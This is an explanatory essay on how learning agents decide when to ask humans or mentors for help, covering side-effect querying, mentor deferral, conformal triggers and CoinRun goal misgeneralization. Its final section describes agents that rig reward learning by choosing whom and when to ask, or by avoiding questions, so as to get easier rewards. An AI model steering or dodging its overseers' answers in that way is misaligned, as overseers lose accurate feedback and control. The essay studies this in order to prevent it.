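*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) considers an agent that knows its task and the dynamics of its environment but not which side effects its user would accept. The agent divides the features of the world into those it may change, those it must not change and those it is unsure about. It treats the last group as forbidden until the user says otherwise.

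In their example, a household robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest path would dirty a carpet, and other paths involve opening a door or moving boxes that may hold something fragile. The agent plans repeatedly to find which features are worth asking about. It first plans as if it were free to change every unknown feature, and the best plan crosses the carpet. It then forbids the carpet and plans again, and the new plan involves a box and a door. It keeps forbidding combinations of the features found so far until no new ones appear. One box and one door never appear in these plans, so the agent has no reason to ask about them. Four features remain, and a pruning rule lets the agent skip 11 of their 16 possible combinations.

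If the agent may ask about only a few features, it chooses them by minimax regret, which means minimizing the most it could lose by not asking about the rest. Suppose the delivery robot's permitted route takes 20 minutes, a route that leaves a garden gate open takes 12, and one that flattens a lawn takes 14. The robot can ask about either the gate or the lawn, but not both. If it asks about the gate, the worst case is that the customer refuses but would have allowed the lawn route, so the delivery takes 6 minutes longer than necessary. If it asks about the lawn, the worst case is that the customer refuses but would have allowed the gate route, so the delivery takes 8 minutes longer than necessary. The robot therefore asks about the gate. It doesn't ask whether it may repaint a wall, because none of its possible plans would do that.

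Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 random layouts of a small grid with ten carpets. It beat the best known heuristic most clearly when the agent could ask about four of ten relevant carpets. Simpler methods did about as well when the agent could ask about very few carpets or nearly all of them. An extension let the agent restore a feature before finishing. Closing a door took only one extra step, so the agent used its question on the carpet instead of the door.

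Computing all these plans can take a long time, but shortcuts in choosing the question don't make the agent less safe. It still changes nothing without permission, so a poor question only wastes time. Its safety does depend on the feature list and the dynamics being right. The method covers changes the agent makes, so it misses driving over ice, which changes nothing about the street. To cover the winter example, the designer would have to add a feature such as "the robot has driven on ice".

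Sometimes an agent doesn't know of any safe plan. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh try to minimize the number of side effects the agent must ask about before it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

### Planning around an answer that will come later

If both routes start along the same street and ice is forecast, the robot can send the question 1.5 minutes before it reaches the fork and keep driving. It then loses no time waiting, so the total time spent on the question falls from 2 minutes to half a minute, and asking is worthwhile even for one delivery. To find this plan, the robot has to treat asking as one of its actions and consider what it could usefully do before the reply.

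Assistance games formalise this as a game between a person and an assistant who share a goal that the assistant can't observe. The assistant can learn about the goal from anything the person does, as well as from answers to its questions. If a customer spreads salt on the path, the robot can learn something about ice without interrupting them. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, argue that this approach avoids problems with RLHF such as incentives to deceive the user. They also say that researchers had explored it only in simple settings because it requires solving intractable planning problems under uncertainty. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, claim the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a repeated version in which the assistant sees only the person's actions. They compare the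 assistant's results with those of the best joint plan in hindsight.

### Handing the decision to a mentor

An agent can also ask someone to choose the action. For example, a company might have an operator who takes over when the robot requests it. The operator doesn't have to explain the customer's preferences but does have to act on them. If the operator drives onto the ice, the robot learns to do the same.

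Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that decides at every step whether to defer:

1. It keeps a posterior over models of the world, including the rewards, and another over models of the mentor.
2. It takes the most probable world-models until they cover a fixed share of the posterior, such as 95%, and finds the policy with the best worst case among them.
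3. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random from the posteriors and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world.
4. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value plus a random positive amount, or if its own worst-case value is zero.

Values lie between 0 and 1. If the agent's worst case is 0.5, the sampled mentor would get 0.8, and the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the agent defers 15% of the time, because that is how often the random amount is less than the 0.3 difference. The agent is more likely to defer when the mentor might do much better.

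Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. They also prove that, for a broad class of events, the designer can make the agent pessimistic enough that it will probably never be the first to cause such an event. The designer doesn't need to know which event to worry about. If no robot has ever driven onto ice, the agent very probably won't do it unless the mentor does it first. The protection ends once the mentor has done it, even by mistake.

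The proof assumes that the true world and the true mentor are both among the models the agent considers. The agent also receives the true reward at every step, but the delivery robot never observes how much the customer minded. The calculations are intractable in general.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, do not use Bayesian inference. In their model, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from what the mentor does. The researchers assume throughout that the mentor's policy generalises locally, meaning that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. They first prove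 that, even with this assumption, asking is not enough in general. If the right action can vary without any pattern from one kind of situation to the next, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor never would.

A further assumption is that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense. The agent keeps a weight on each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. It asks the mentor at random times to update the weights. Otherwise, it draws a policy and finds the closest past situation in which the mentor chose the action that this policy proposes. If that situation is too far from the current one, the agent asks the mentor.

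This is a better trigger than novelty alone because it depends on the proposed action. The robot may have seen many icy streets, but if the mentor has driven straight ahead only on dry ones, the robot asks before driving straight ahead on ice. The robot still needs a sensible measure of distance between situations. Black ice looks like wet pavement, so camera images of the two are close together even though the right actions differ.

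Under these assumptions, the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and its rate of asking falls toward zero. The guaranteed upper bound on that rate falls slowly, though. With n features describing the situation, the bound after T steps is proportional to T^(−1/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving it takes about 16,000 times as many steps with three features and about 4 trillion times as many with ten. These are worst-case bounds, and an agent in a less hostile world may need to ask far fewer questions.

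An agent that only has to avoid catastrophe could do so by staying in the depot. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result to an agent that must also earn reward when some mistakes are permanent. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state, so an agent that ruins its prospects early doesn't count as successful just because it does as well as it can afterwards. The average reward lost per step and the average number of questions per step both fall to zero. The proof again relies on local generalisation, and both papers assume that the mentor replies before the agent has to act.

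### A trigger with an error rate

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee based on an error rate the designer chooses, such as 10%. The method uses that rate to set the threshold at which the agent asks.

Suppose the customer has told the robot which route they wanted on 99 past occasions. For each, the designer records the surprise, which is one minus the probability that the robot's model gave to the route the customer chose. The threshold is the 90th lowest of these 99 numbers. For a new choice, the robot lists every route whose surprise would be at or below the threshold. If the list contains one route, the robot takes it, and if it contains several, it asks.

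The guarantee assumes that the new choice comes from the same source as the 99 old ones. Its surprise is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 lowest. In those cases, the list includes the route the customer wants. The guarantee holds even if the model is inaccurate, but a bad model produces longer lists and more questions.

The argument fails when the new choice comes from a different environment than the earlier ones. Suppose the 99 choices were all made in summer and the threshold is 0.75, so the list includes every route with a probability of at least 25%. At the winter fork, a model that uses the mean weights gives A a probability of 88% and B 12%, so the list contains only A and the robot drives onto the ice without asking. If every customer has an ice weight of −3, the robot will be wrong at nearly every such fork,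 although the designer set the error rate at 10%. A model that averages over the whole posterior gives A about 68% and B 32%, so it would list both and ask. The guarantee doesn't cover the winter fork, so the result there depends on whether the model kept its uncertainty about ice.

Even without a shift, the 10% error limit is an average over all choices, so if 5% of streets are icy, the robot could be wrong on every one of them and still meet it. Conformal prediction also doesn't account for the stakes, so the robot asks about near ties that hardly matter. The designer can restore the guarantee for winter by collecting winter choices and recalculating the threshold, as with held-out comparisons.

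### Asking for help in CoinRun

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested triggers for asking for help in CoinRun, the game in which agents trained with the coin at the right-hand end later ran past it when it was elsewhere. They trained a second agent as the mentor, on levels with the coin in random places. When the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose its next action. They ran each method on 1,000 levels and compared how often the agent reached the coin when it asked for help at the same rate.

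The first five triggers used the agent's uncertainty about its next action, and all did better than never asking. But the agent mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when the coin appeared in an unusual place. It was confident about running right, so it became unsure only when that stopped working.

The researchers then tried a standard anomaly detector, which scores how unlike the training data an observation is. It did better than the action-based triggers, especially when it used the agent's internal representation of the scene. The improvement was barely noticeable when it used the raw image, perhaps because the coin takes up so few pixels. But an agent that asked at random times did about as well as the detector and clearly better than the action-based triggers. Trinh and colleagues suspect random asking worked because it spread the help over the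 whole level, including the part before the coin.

To find out whether a better trigger was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two triggers on the test levels themselves, which a real designer couldn't do. Both did far better than every other method and even better than the mentor alone. The one given the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one given only the agent's internal representation asked less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%). It asked near ledges, where the coin often was. They conclude that the agent's representation probably doesn't include the coin. During training, the agent could get the reward just by running right, so it didn't need to represent the coin.

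The most serious problem for triggers based on what the agent has learned is that a feature that made no difference in training may be missing from the agent's representation. A detector that works from this representation then can't notice when the feature starts to matter. A detector that works from the raw image could pick up the coin, but it could also pick up every irrelevant change of scenery. The experiment covers only one game and one training method. The mentor also supplied single actions instead of correcting the agent's goal, so the agent would have needed the same help again in the next level.

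The random baseline is a useful check for any agent that asks questions, including one built on a language model. Suppose a coding agent receives 100 tasks, 20 of which leave out something it needs to know. If it asks about 20 tasks chosen at random, it will catch four of the incomplete ones on average, miss 16 and interrupt the user needlessly 16 times. A better agent that asks just as often might catch 15, miss five and interrupt needlessly five times. An evaluator can tell the two agents apart only by knowing which tasks needed a question.

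### When there is no time to ask

A robot that travels at 2 metres per second and sees the ice from 3 metres away will reach it in 1.5 seconds, and no customer will reply that fast. The mentor proofs don't cover this case. The rule still applies, but the downside of asking is now whatever happens while the robot waits.

Often the robot can get more time by slowing down or stopping. But a robot that stops in the middle of a road to wait for a reply may be in more danger than it would be on the ice. It therefore needs a default action for each situation where it can't wait, which a risk-averse planner can supply. It can also ask early. If it checks the forecast in the morning, it has hours to ask about ice. Driving more slowly on unfamiliar streets also gives it more time to react.

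### When people approve by habit

Zhang and colleagues reject asking about every unknown feature because it would be too tedious for the user. The answers would also be less reliable if users got tired and stopped thinking about them.

Suppose half of all customers don't mind ice and half have an ice weight of −3. The robot asks, "May I take the icy route?" The first group says yes. In the second group, a fraction h says yes out of habit and the rest say no. Without asking, the robot would take B, because A is better by 2 for one half and worse by 10 for the other. If it takes A after every yes, the average gain per delivery is

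½ × 2 − ½ × h × 10 = 1 − 5h minutes.

When nobody answers by habit (h = 0), asking gains a minute per delivery. When h reaches 20%, asking gains nothing, and the robot should take B even after a yes. If h is 50% and the robot treats every yes as sincere, it loses 1.5 minutes per delivery compared with never asking.

The habit may depend on how many questions came before. If each needless question raised h by one percentage point, 20 questions about repainted walls would cancel the entire value of the question about ice. The rule therefore has to count the harm each question does to later answers, as well as the time it takes.

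The wording also matters. If the robot asks "A or B?" in random order, someone who isn't paying attention picks the icy route only half the time. By the same calculation, the gain becomes 1 − 3h, which is positive as long as fewer than a third of customers in each group answer without thinking. The designer can estimate h by occasionally asking a question whose answer is already known, though this uses up some of the customer's patience too.

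### When the agent can steer the answer

An agent that asks questions during deployment chooses whom to ask, when, and in what words. If its score depends on the reward function it ends up with, it may have a reason to choose them to get the answer that gives it a higher score. Suppose the robot takes a customer's reply at face value. It scores route A at −10 if the customer says the ice is fine, and takes route B and scores −12 if the customer objects. If the robot has learned that hurried customers tend to say the ice is fine, it can expect a higher score by asking when the customer is in a hurry.

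*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child adopts whatever goal the parent names, and a banker's reward is easier to get. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. The paper calls such a learning process riggable. In an unriggable process, no choice of actions changes the expected result of the learning. A stronger requirement is that the process be uninfluenceable, meaning that the right reward is a fact about the world, which answers can reveal but not change.

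The agents trained on a version of this story in a grid of 12 squares. A banker received a reward of 10 for collecting money, a doctor received 1 for collecting a stethoscope, and each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The mother's answer counted as the correct one.

- When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the riggable agent walked to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, then went back for the money. It scored 9.5, while an agent that went straight for the money scored 9.9.
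- When both would say "doctor", the riggable agent avoided them. As long as it didn't ask, it counted each goal as 50% likely, so it went for the money and expected a score of 4.9. Its true score was −0.1.
- When each parent was independently equally likely to give either answer, the process was unriggable but the agent could still influence it. The agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected 5.2 and truly scored 2.45, compared with 5.0 for an agent that asked the mother.

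The second agent's refusal to ask sets it apart from an ordinary Bayesian learner. If the customer's reward is fixed and the learner models the answers correctly, a free answer can never lower the expected reward, so the learner has no reason to avoid one. A correct model has to include any influence on the answers that the agent could exploit. If a robot knows that hurried customers are more likely to accept ice, it must give their answers less weight, and it then gains nothing by waiting until they are in a hurry.

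Armstrong and colleagues also propose a general remedy. The agent pursues the reward it would have learned if it had followed a fixed default policy, such as always asking the mother. It can still ask other people, but their answers count only as evidence of what the mother would have said. In the experiments, this agent avoided all three failures.

But the remedy requires the designer to decide in advance whose answer counts and what "asking" means. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. People want to keep that ability because nobody can foresee everything, which is also why they want the agent to ask. A designer can at least fix some of the choices the agent would otherwise make, for example by having the software send every question about ice to the account holder, in standard wording, as soon as the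 forecast includes frost.
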